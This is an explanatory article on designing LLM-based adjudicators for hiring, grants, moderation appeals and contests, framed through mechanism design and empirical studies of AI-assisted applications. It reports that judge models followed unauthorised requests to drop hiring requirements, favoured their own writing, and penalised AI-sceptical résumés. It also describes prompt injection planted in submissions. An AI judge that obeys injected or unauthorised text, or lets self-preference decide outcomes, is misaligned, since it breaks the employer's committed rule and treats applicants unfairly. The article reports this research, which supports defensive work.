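# Designing AI adjudicators when the parties being judged author all the evidence

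## What the judge sees and what the parties want

An AI adjudicator is a software system, today usually a large language model, that turns written submissions into decisions about the people who wrote them. Employers already commonly use such systems to screen job applicants. The Irish Times (2026), in *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage*, reports that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications. The same design can sort grant proposals, rule on appeals against content moderation or score contest entries. The judge often has little evidence beyond what an interested party chose to write. The theory for building one comes mostly from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker does not.

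### One résumé and its parts

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked language models to judge résumés against a job description for a backend software engineer. The job calls for backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (a database query language) and automated testing. The baseline résumé shows all of these, including three years of work in the programming language Go. Over twenty runs, the model MiniMax-M3 gave this résumé a mean score of 72.0 out of 100. Removing the evidence for three required qualifications lowered the mean to 59.5, while adding evidence for three preferred ones to the baseline raised it to 81.2. But when asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted all three versions every time.

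Whether those 22 points matter depends on the pass mark. At 65 the stripped résumé fails, and at 75 only the enriched one passes. Roy and colleagues looked for the pass mark that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. For MiniMax-M3 it was 53, low enough for all three versions to pass, and for two of the other three models it was 73.

The case has five parts. Quality is how well the engineer would do the job, which the employer wants to know but cannot see. The submission is the résumé. The observable record is whatever the employer can see without relying on the résumé, such as a degree that the university confirms. The decision rule is the model, its instructions and the pass mark, which together turn the text into an outcome. The payoffs are the employer's gain from hiring a good engineer and the applicant's gain from getting hired.

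Another language model wrote the résumés in the experiment, and they describe no real engineers, so a candidate's qualifications are whatever the text says they are. In real hiring, an applicant who has never touched the caching tool Redis can still type "used Redis caching in reporting workflows", one of the additions behind the 81.2. This is manipulation, meaning a change to the submission that raises the score without changing quality.

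Qian and Yu (2026) turn these parts into a model in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*. The employer sees observable quality z, a single number summarizing credentials and work history, but not latent quality x. The applicant submits a report r about x. Understating x carries no penalty, but overstating it lowers the applicant's payoff by c((r − x)/θ), where c rises ever more steeply and θ is gaming ability, or how easily the applicant can manipulate the report. A job is worth 1, so a report that gives the applicant a probability q of acceptance has an expected payoff of q − c((r − x)/θ).

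Suppose c squares its input and the employer accepts every report of 70 or more. An applicant with true quality 62 and θ = 5 would have to overstate by 8, at a cost of (8/5)² = 2.56, which is more than the job is worth, so this applicant does not try for it. Another applicant, with quality 40 and θ = 50, overstates by 30 at a cost of 0.36 and gets the job. Qian and Yu assume that gaming ability is unrelated to latent quality among applicants with the same observable record. They concede that some evidence suggests otherwise, since AI help seems to benefit weaker writers most.

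### Truthful rules, and when they are enough

A rule is strategyproof if no applicant can gain by submitting anything but the truth, whatever the others do. A majority vote between two options is an example, since nobody gets closer to their favourite by voting against it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on the 2007 economics award works through a counterexample, in which a piano sells at the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's sealed bids. If the piano is worth 400 to the seller and the buyer bids 600, a seller who honestly asks for 400 gets 500, while one who asks for 500 gets 550.

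Commitment means the judge fixes the rule in advance and keeps to it after seeing the submissions. An employer that promises to disregard career gaps and then marks them down has not committed, and applicants who expect this will hide their gaps. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) studies the problem in repeated dealings, where the designer can bind itself only for the current round. A truthful answer gives the designer information it can use in the next round, so the applicant may prefer to lie now.

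By the revelation principle, if a rule produces some outcome when people respond to it in their own interest, another rule can produce the same outcome while giving everyone reason to tell the truth. For example, if each bidder's best move in a sealed-bid auction is to offer half of what the item is worth to them, the auctioneer can instead ask for true values and halve them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches the general proof. For any original rule, one can build a direct rule that asks people only for their type, looks up the message that type would have sent under the original rule, and makes the same decision. Anyone who could gain by lying to the direct rule could also have gained under the original rule by sending another type's message. By assumption, everyone was already sending the message that served them best, so nobody can gain by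 lying.

This makes a designer's work much easier, because they can limit the search for the best rule to truthful ones. But the proof assumes that everyone can send everyone else's message without expense, effort or penalty, and that assumption often fails for adjudicators.

Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, uses a crate of produce to show how the revelation principle can fail. The crate is fresh, decent or rotten, and the buyer wants it unless it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to the seller, who can use dyes and scents to make the produce seem better. Making decent produce look fresh costs 10, making rotten produce look decent costs 10, and making rotten produce look fresh costs 30. If the buyer accepts anything that looks decent or better, the seller of a rotten crate can spend 10 to disguise it and make a profit of 10. If the buyer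 accepts only what looks fresh, that seller would have to spend 30 to earn 20, so he doesn't try, while the seller of a decent crate spends 10 and makes the sale. The buyer then gets every fresh or decent crate and no rotten ones, but only because sellers disguise decent produce as fresh. No truthful rule can match this, because any rule that accepts decent produce as it is also accepts rotten produce disguised as decent.

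In hiring, the equivalent is a pass mark set above what the job needs, in the expectation that adequate applicants will polish their applications enough to reach it. This can select the right people, but it requires adequate applicants to spend effort on polishing and rejects those who won't.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, study the case where one type either can or cannot pass for another and everybody wants the same outcome. In this case, the revelation principle holds exactly when imitation is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B, and B for C, then A can pass for C. When imitation is not transitive, finding the best rule is NP-hard even if the only outcomes are accept and reject, so no known method finds it quickly in every case.

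### Free claims, costly claims and hard evidence

So a great deal turns on what a given applicant can say and at what price. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, sorts the possibilities.

Anyone can say "I learn fast" or "this post was satire" with no effort or penalty. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Suppose one wording brings a 60 percent chance of acceptance and another 40 percent. Every applicant wants to be accepted, so they all use the first wording, and the judge learns nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues call the classification problem "hopeless" when anyone can report anything.

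Other claims take effort, like a tailored cover letter or a take-home assignment. The judge can learn little from that effort unless better applicants find it easier. In the economist Michael Spence's account of education, which Sobel retells, able workers find schooling easier, so an employer can infer ability from years of study even if the schooling taught them nothing useful.

Hard evidence is a document or fact that someone can produce only if it is true of them. It often proves a claim in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show by playing that they are at least that good, but cannot prove that they are no better, since anyone can play badly on purpose.

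*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats free claims and unforgeable evidence as two ends of a scale set by the cost of lying. That cost can come from penalties after a random check, the work of falsifying, or a plain dislike of lying. As it rises, reports approach the truth, and as it falls, the parties with the strongest cases crowd together on the same inflated messages. In between, almost everyone overstates and the reader discounts accordingly, so someone who tells the literal truth looks worse than they are.

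The same sentence can also be a different kind of submission depending on whether anyone checks it. "Three years of Go at a payments company" is a free claim if nobody calls the company and close to hard evidence if the hiring employer always does. The designer therefore has some control over which kind of submission the judge receives, and that determines which rules are worth considering. With only free claims, the judge must rely on the observable record or on chance. With claims that take effort, it can learn something, but what it learns depends on who finds the effort easy, and the applicants have to do the extra work. With hard evidence, it can ask for proof and draw conclusions when none arrives. Language models now make much of the writing that used to take effort nearly effortless.

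### Hiring, grants, appeals and contests

The settings differ in ways that affect the choice of rule. The table shows the typical case, but some employers, funders and platforms differ from it.

| | Hiring | Grant review | Moderation appeals | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are places limited? | Yes | Yes, by the budget | No, any number can succeed | Yes |
| Does the judge learn quality later? | Partly, for those hired | Partly, years later, for funded projects | Seldom | Seldom |
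| Does anyone oppose the applicant? | No | No | Sometimes, the platform or whoever complained | No |
| Can applicants try again? | Yes, elsewhere at once | Usually, in a later round | Often only once | At the next edition |

Manipulation has different effects when places are limited. Suppose polishing an application adds nine points to every applicant's score. If the pass mark stays at 70, everyone whose honest score was between 61 and 70 now gets in. If there are ten places for the ten best scores, the same ten people get in as if nobody had polished. But if only some applicants gain the nine points, any who get in undeservedly take places from others. Appellants in moderation cases don't compete for places, so one party's false story doesn't hurt the next appellant, though it may harm whoever the post was about.

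A judge could correct itself if it later learned the quality of what it had judged, but even in hiring this feedback is incomplete, because an employer finds out about its bad hires and never about the good engineers it turned away. An opponent can supply some of the missing information. A user who reported a post may know exactly which part of the appeal is false, whereas rivals for a job or a prize never see the application and so cannot answer it. Retries also matter, because each rejection reveals a little about the judge's rule.

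In an essay contest, the text may itself be what the judge is evaluating, so it is fair for entrants to improve it, provided they make the improvements themselves.

### What a language model changes

A language model is cheap to run. Roy and colleagues ran 16,800 résumé evaluations for one part of their study, more than any panel of recruiters would do. An employer can afford to have a model read every application in full and to test it before relying on it, which few employers could do with human screeners.

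Applicants can often query the same model that screens them. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes a résumé screener built on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which runs on the employer's own machines to keep personal data away from outside companies. After seeing sample résumés, it outperformed a commercial model, GPT-5-nano, across several versions of the correct answers. Applicants can also download Qwen3-8B and test their résumés on it, though the employer's instructions and pass mark may stay private.

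The judge's preferences are also stable. A hiring panel's members and moods change, but a model with fixed weights applies the same preferences to every application at every firm that uses it. Some of those preferences have little to do with merit. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested several presentations of the same candidate profiles, discarding any version that altered the underlying evidence. Screening decisions still shifted with presentation across six set-ups of open models. This gives applicants a reason to look for a presentation that helps them, though showing that a particular style wins reliably would require direct measurements of gaming.

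A language model judge receives its instructions and the evidence in one stream of text. A human recruiter who finds "shortlist this candidate" in a résumé knows that the applicant has no authority to say so. A language model has to infer from context which words are rules and which are material to assess. Parties can exploit this through prompt injection, which is placing text in a submission to steer the judge instead of informing it.

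The employer's own staff can exploit it too. Roy and colleagues had users without the necessary permission ask the judge to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied 65 percent of the time. Spelling out who may change the rules cut this to 6 percent, and marking the request as user-written text brought it to about 1 percent. An employer may therefore sincerely commit to its published rule and still run a judge that any recruiter can persuade to break it.

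### Accuracy and fairness

Two tests apply to any decision rule, accuracy and fairness. A rule is accurate if the better applicants get in, and fair if equally good applicants have equal chances, whatever their names, style or ability to game the rule.

Accuracy is hard to measure from outside. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes a shortage of large résumé collections that have a known true ranking and weren't in models' training data. The researchers instead construct résumés so that they know the correct order, a method Roy and colleagues borrowed. This can detect when a judge overlooks missing qualifications, but it can't show whether high scorers do the job well, and it assumes the résumés are true.

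Individual decisions can be unfair even when average scores show no bias. Roy and colleagues attached Indian names to their résumés and found no statistically significant link between scores and surnames associated with the country's protected castes and tribes. The model GPT-OSS-120B nevertheless scored the same version of a mid-level IT résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and at 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. With a pass mark of 73, the cutoff that best fits that model's own yes-or-no answers, only Duraisamy passes. The researchers chose this pair afterwards as an example, and other pairs diverged in the opposite direction, so the gap looks more like noise than a consistent bias.

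A rule can do well on accuracy and badly on equal treatment, or the reverse. If ten strong and ten weak applicants compete for ten places, a lottery treats equals equally and gives, on average, half the places to strong applicants. If the judge instead rewards polish, and eight of the strong applicants and two of the weak ones have it, strong applicants get eight of the ten places, but the two strong applicants without polish have no chance.

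## Claims that cost nothing, and writing that used to cost effort

A short proof shows why claims that take no effort to make can't help a judge pick better applicants, whether the judge is a language model or a human.

### The basic limit

Let p(m) be the chance of acceptance for an applicant who submits text m, holding fixed the observable record and everyone else's submissions. Some text m* gives the highest chance. Every applicant wants acceptance and can submit m* as easily as any other text, so everyone's chance is p(m*), regardless of quality.

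Asking applicants for the truth doesn't help, because the only strategyproof rules ignore the text. Let S be a strong applicant's honest account, W a weak applicant's honest account, and p the chance of success from sending a given account. Under a strategyproof rule, the weak applicant gains nothing by sending S, so p(W) ≥ p(S), and the strong applicant gains nothing by sending W, so p(S) ≥ p(W). The two chances are therefore equal, and the same argument applies to every pair of honest accounts.

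Commitment and randomisation don't get around this, because p can be any function. The judge can still treat people with different records differently. One applicant's text can also change other people's chances, as long as it doesn't change that applicant's own.

Suppose a platform has wrongly removed 40 percent of the posts now under appeal, and only the posts' authors know the context that would settle each case. If the platform rejects every appeal, it gets 60 percent of cases right, and no reader, however capable, can do better by reading the appeals.

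Every method of getting information from interested parties must drop one of the proof's assumptions. When writing takes effort, the dropped assumption is that sending S takes none. Hard evidence drops the assumption that anyone can send S. With an audit, anyone can still send S, but the outcome also depends on what the audit finds, so sending S is risky for a weak applicant. An opponent gives the judge a second source who would rather the applicant lost.

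### Free talk between people who partly agree

The proof also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel dropped this assumption in 1982, in what became the standard model of cheap talk. In their model, one person knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then makes a decision. The message has no direct effect on either person's payoff. The two want similar but not identical decisions.

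Say a funder sets the size of each grant. Projects need anything from $0 to $100,000, with every figure equally likely, and only the applicant knows how much their project needs. The funder wants to give exactly that amount. The applicant wants $10,000 more, but no more than that, because unspent money brings paperwork. If the funder took exact figures at face value, every applicant would add $10,000, so the funder can't trust exact figures.

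A cruder question works better. The funder offers two boxes, "small" and "large", and gives $15,000 for the first and $65,000 for the second. An applicant who needs $20,000 and would like $30,000 is better off ticking "small". An applicant who needs $30,000 would like $40,000, which is $25,000 away from both grants, so applicants who need less than $30,000 tick "small" and those who need more tick "large". The two groups need $15,000 and $65,000 on average, so the funder has no reason to change the amounts. If applicants want more than $10,000 extra, the cutoff falls, and once they want $25,000 extra, the funder can learn nothing from free messages.

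The choice between accepting and rejecting an applicant leaves no such common ground, because nearly every applicant wants to be accepted. Other decisions in the same process do leave some. For example, an applicant who hates night shifts has good reason to say so when the employer is choosing between two teams. A designer can get honest answers to questions like this just by asking, as long as the answers don't affect who gets in.

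### When effort separates applicants

Spence's 1973 argument about schooling also applies to application letters. Suppose a job is worth 100 to any applicant. Writing a tailored letter takes time and trouble equivalent to 60 for a strong applicant and 150 for a weak one, who has to learn the subject first. The employer accepts everyone who sends such a letter and nobody else. A strong applicant who writes one gains 40, while a weak applicant would lose 50, so only strong applicants write them.

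Spence's condition requires the reward for sending the signal to be above the strong applicant's cost and below the weak applicant's. The reward depends on the value of the job and on how much the signal raises the chance of getting it. If the job is worth 100 and a letter raises the chance of acceptance from zero to only 50 percent, the letter is worth 50, and even strong applicants stop writing if a letter costs them more than that.

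Now suppose a language model cuts the effort of writing a letter to 5 units for both strong and weak applicants. Everyone who writes gains 95, so everyone writes, and the employer learns nothing from the letters. Asking for more letters doesn't restore the signal, because twenty letters would take 100 units for strong and weak applicants alike. If the effort had instead fallen to 6 for strong applicants and 15 for weak ones, the employer could have restored the signal by asking for ten letters. So easier writing destroys the signal only if it also closes the gap in effort between strong and weak applicants.

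Applicants do gain from saving the effort. Under the old rule, each strong applicant gave up 60 to win a job worth 100.

### Tailored proposals before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this kind of collapse on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

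A language model measured tailoring by scoring proposals on nine questions. Five concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the post and understood the task, and these count double. The other four cover general qualities like clear English and relevant experience. A near-copy of another proposal by the same worker gets no credit for tailoring. Total scores range from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

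Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's odds of getting a job with a budget of $30 to $250 as much as a $25.67 price cut. In the months after late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. General qualities such as polish had no detectable value to employers even in the earlier period.

Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application sent more tailored proposals, and hired workers whose proposals were more tailored were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star finish. Time spent on the application still predicted one, but employers can't see that time. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

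The proposals' average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer infer much about the worker from the difference.

These figures are all measured, but the paper's main result, about who gets the jobs, comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, in which each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. They assume a version of Spence's condition, in which abler workers find both the total effort and each extra bit of it easier. From the data they estimate the chance of winning at each combination of price and effort, then infer the ability and cost that would make each worker's actual choice the best one. Roughly, they count a worker as able if the worker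 puts in more effort than the odds would justify for most people, because effort must be easier for that worker.

Next they remove the information in the proposals. Workers compete on price, and employers judge ability only from a worker's reputation, country and time of arrival at the job post. In this simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Hiring falls most, by 24 percent, for able workers who also need high pay.

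Two of the model's estimates explain why able workers lose so much. The traits that employers can still see account for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Abler workers also tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers choose on price. Average wages fall by 5 percent, but the combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1 percent, because employers pay less for the less able workers they hire and workers no longer spend time on proposals.

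The 19 and 14 percent figures come from a simulation, not from counts of who won jobs after 2022. The simulation removes signalling altogether, whereas tailoring still had some value to employers in 2024. It also doesn't let employers respond in new ways, such as by interviewing more people. And it assumes that effort is easier for more able workers. The measured link between tailoring and five-star jobs supports that assumption, but only for the workers employers hired.

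### What employers did instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over a shorter period, January to September 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. On 19 April 2023 the site added a button, without warning, that drafts a proposal from the job post. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had it.

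This allowed a comparison between workers with and without the button. Cui and colleagues measure tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shares with the job post. Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had tailored least beforehand gained most, which narrowed the gap between workers, and that narrowing makes a signal fail.

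Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by about 5 percent. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Cui and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

The larger change was in how employers read proposals. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes reviews of past jobs on the site, strengthened by 22 percent.

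These figures compare the whole market before and after the button's launch, so they are weaker evidence of its effect than a comparison of workers with and without it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier. But the value of tailoring still drops when the analysis allows for a separate effect of GPT-4.

The increase in callbacks from tailoring a proposal shrank by 70 percent for proposals written with the button and by 36 percent for those written without it. Some workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT, which the researchers can't observe. But employers couldn't be sure who had done their own writing, and they seem to have given everyone less credit for tailoring.

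Within a month, employers who had hired on the site before the launch cut the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and employers who had not hired there before cut it by a little over a quarter. An AI judge with fixed weights and instructions would not make this correction. Somebody would have to notice that tailoring had lost its meaning and change the rule.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to a hire or a completed project. This is fairly consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the totals also barely change and the harm lies in who gets the work. Cui and colleagues don't estimate workers' ability, so they can't tell whether weaker workers took jobs from stronger ones.

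The turn to work histories is less reassuring than the steady totals suggest. If Galdin and Silbert are right, reputation reveals very little of the ability that proposals used to reveal. Reputation also doesn't help newcomers. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84 percent of applicants had never won a job on the site, though they sent only about a fifth of the applications.

What workers do with the AI's draft may still carry some information. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of pressing the button. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than they usually did, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44 percent. Workers may take more care over jobs that suit them, so this doesn't show that editing improves the chance of an offer.

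### When writing help makes judging easier

The best evidence on the other side is *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025). In 2021 an online job market gave a random half of its new jobseekers a tool that flagged errors and clumsy phrasing in their profiles, which serve as résumés. Jobseekers who had the tool got hired 8 percent more often, and at 10 percent higher wages.

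The working-paper version (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes the experiment, which covered 480,948 people. Employers hired about 3.1 percent of those without the tool in their first month, and about 3.3 percent of those with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative increase runs from 3 to 13 percent. The worst spellers accounted for most of the improvement in spelling.

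If clean writing had been a signal of ability, the tool would have made it less reliable, and employers would have regretted some of the extra hires. Their private ratings showed no sign of regret, averaging 8.84 out of 10 for workers with the tool and 8.835 for workers without it. The study had an estimated 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the extra hires had been worse by a fifth of a standard deviation.

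Their explanation is that clear writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. In their model, a worker who writes a good résumé reveals their true productivity, and the effort of writing one does not depend on that productivity. When writing becomes easier, more workers reveal how productive they are.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because a weak applicant in the model can't send a strong applicant's text, and writing more clearly only makes the weakness easier to see. That assumption seems reasonable for a grammar checker, which can't add three years of Go experience to a résumé. It seems less so for a generative tool, which can produce the content as well as correct it.

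The experiment has other limits. Employers had no reason to change how they read profiles, since only new members had the tool and nobody announced it. The study also couldn't measure whether the extra hires took work from other people. And its result is hard to reconcile with Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers on Freelancer.com put no detectable value on general writing quality, though the measure of quality in that study combined grammar with tone and stated experience.

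Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. What matters, they argue, is whom the AI helps most. In their model the quality of a pitch is

s = a + e + g + ε

where a is effort, e is expertise, g is the boost that this particular person gets from AI, and ε is noise. Without AI, g drops out. The evaluator sees only s and wants to know e.

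If AI gives everyone the same boost, the evaluator can subtract it and judge as accurately as before. If the boost varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to expertise, it adds noise. A boost that goes mostly to non-experts usually makes judging harder still, because it also narrows the gap between them and the experts. A boost that goes mostly to experts widens that gap, and can make judging easier if the widening outweighs the added noise.

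AI must favour experts fairly strongly for a pitch to reveal as much about expertise as it did without AI. In an illustration, Cowgill and colleagues give expertise and noise a variance of 1 each and the AI boost a variance of 2. Effort is the same for everyone in equilibrium, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With these values, the pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise without AI. With AI, the share is (1 + c)²/(4 + 2c), where c is the covariance between expertise and boost, a measure of how far the two rise together. If they are unrelated, c is 0 and the share drops to a quarter. It returns to half only when c reaches about 0.62, which is a correlation of 0.44.

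Cowgill and colleagues then measured the covariance in experiments in spring and summer 2023. They recruited 343 people to write job or business pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

With ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9 percent, depending on the measure, though the plain average of squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. The evaluators gave the average writer a 45 percent chance of being an expert with or without ChatGPT, but with it they were worse at telling which writers were experts. The covariance was −0.012, so ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more, although this estimate is also of borderline significance.

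For writers from countries where English is not the main language, the covariance was positive, at 0.056. ChatGPT appears to have made evaluators more accurate about these writers on one measure of error and to have made almost no difference on the other. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know their field's English vocabulary can steer ChatGPT better than people who don't.

That advantage may not have lasted. Current models have far more subject knowledge than the ChatGPT of 2023, which should help non-experts most. If so, the experiments understate how much evaluators lose today.

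The evaluators seem to have noticed the loss. On average, they said they would pay $39.37 for a background check or market research on a writer who had used ChatGPT, and $37.27 for one who hadn't, though these payments were hypothetical. In a follow-up survey about other ways to judge job candidates, the most common choice was an interview.

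## How applicants write for AI judges, and what moves the scores

The employers on Freelancer.com read the proposals themselves. Applicants write differently when they expect a model to read their work, partly because of what they think it will score highly. Models do score some kinds of writing higher than others, but not always the kinds applicants expect.

### What people change when an AI will judge them

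*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half expected an AI assessor and half expected a person, and nobody learned what the task was. People who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

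Those answers had no consequences for the people who gave them, but the effect also appeared in a study where the answers did. In that study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, knowing that admission to a research pool depended on the ranking. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10 (all at the top) to 26 (all at the bottom). The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18 for people who expected a human.

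The cause seems to be applicants' guesses about what AI values. People asked to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong described themselves much as they would to a human. When told that an algorithm might also consider emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did to a human. An employer can therefore change how applicants describe themselves by what it tells them about its judge, whether or not it is true. Telling applicants that AI handles the early stages and a human makes the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

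In one study, people who described themselves without expecting an assessor had an average analytical rating of 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. So people adjust for human assessors too, but less than half as much as for AI. An employer who accepted everyone scoring above 6 would accept 27 percent of participants only when they expected an AI. Participants gave their two sets of answers at least four days apart, so some of that 27 percent may be the usual variation when people answer the same questions twice.

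The field evidence is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork in two versions, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive to analytical, averaging 4.41 in the AI version and 4.02 in the human version. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

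Expecting an AI judge can also change how much work people do. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its image. About half expected ChatGPT to grade them and the rest expected a graduate student. People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, against 10 percent in the other group, which suggests they used more outside help.

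Three graduate students and GPT-4o then graded every caption out of 9. GPT-4o gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT than to those written for a human (6.05 against 6.32), while the students gave them slightly higher ones (5.07 against 4.97). Among captions of equal length, the students and GPT-4o both gave higher grades to those written for a human. Almog and colleagues conclude that people produce more under AI assessment but at lower quality. However, longer captions usually contained more detail, and the students gave about one point more for an extra 100 characters, while GPT-4o gave half a point more. The captions written for ChatGPT were worse for their length, but not clearly worse overall.

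People who expected a human grader wrote shorter captions, even though the human graders rewarded length more than GPT-4o did. People can guess wrong about what either kind of judge prefers. Employers still have a strong reason to use AI judges, since grading all the captions cost $11.67 with GPT-4o and $6,480 with student graders.

### Models that prefer their own writing

An applicant who knows a model's actual preferences can write to suit them instead of guessing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 real résumés written by people before chatbots became common. They removed the summary at the top of each and had a language model write a new one, within the usual range of lengths, from the rest of the résumé. The same model then compared the two summaries, shown in random order, and chose the one it judged stronger.

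Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human's. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human's 9 percent.

A model might choose its own summary because that summary is better written, so the researchers tried to rule this out in two ways. First, they used a regression to control for the features of the text they could measure, such as length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The five larger models tested still had gaps of 67 to 82 points, with GPT-4o's the largest. Second, 18 people compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the human readers preferred the human-written one. Both checks suggest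 that better writing doesn't fully explain the models' preference, though the regression can't account for qualities the researchers didn't measure, and the panel of readers was small.

Models showed much less preference for their own writing over another model's. With the same statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama by 12 to 16 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the researchers used the human readers' choices as the standard of quality. For applicants facing these judges, using any capable model seems to matter more than using the employer's model.

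To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each entered twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge shortlisted four of the ten entries. Depending on the occupation, entries with the judge's own summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields like sales and accounting. In a real pool, candidates also differ in their qualifications, so writing style would affect the shortlist less.

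A study with newer models suggests that AI judges favour some models' cover letters much less when they also see the candidate's CV. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, with fifty candidates per job. Nine of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When judges saw only the letters, those by the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above average, and those by the least favoured, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.53 points below. When judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. Some judges still favoured letters they had written themselves, by as much as 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference.

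Small differences in score can still change who gets selected. Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into 25 stronger and 25 weaker ones and gave the two groups letters written by different models. In the worst combination, which model wrote the letters was alone enough to push an average of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates below weaker ones.

The experiment had no human-written letters, so it can't show whether the much larger gap between human and AI writing has narrowed in newer models. But the judges in Xu and colleagues' main comparison saw only the summaries, and their preferences might also have been weaker if they had read the whole résumé.

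Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the other, two very small models with little self-preference voted alongside the judge, and the majority decided. The table shows each judge's gap in points.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction to ignore authorship | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
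| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Adding two voters who chose at random would also halve the gap, from 82 to 41 points in GPT-4o's case, so much of the vote's improvement could come from noise. The vote still looks like the better remedy, but an employer would need to check that the panel picks the better résumé before relying on it.

### Other preferences, and inconsistency

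Models can also favour particular opinions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compares versions of the same résumé that express different attitudes to AI. Most of the models tested preferred a version that expressed trust in AI, was neutral about it or didn't mention it over one that expressed scepticism. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight, which some employers would count in the applicant's favour.

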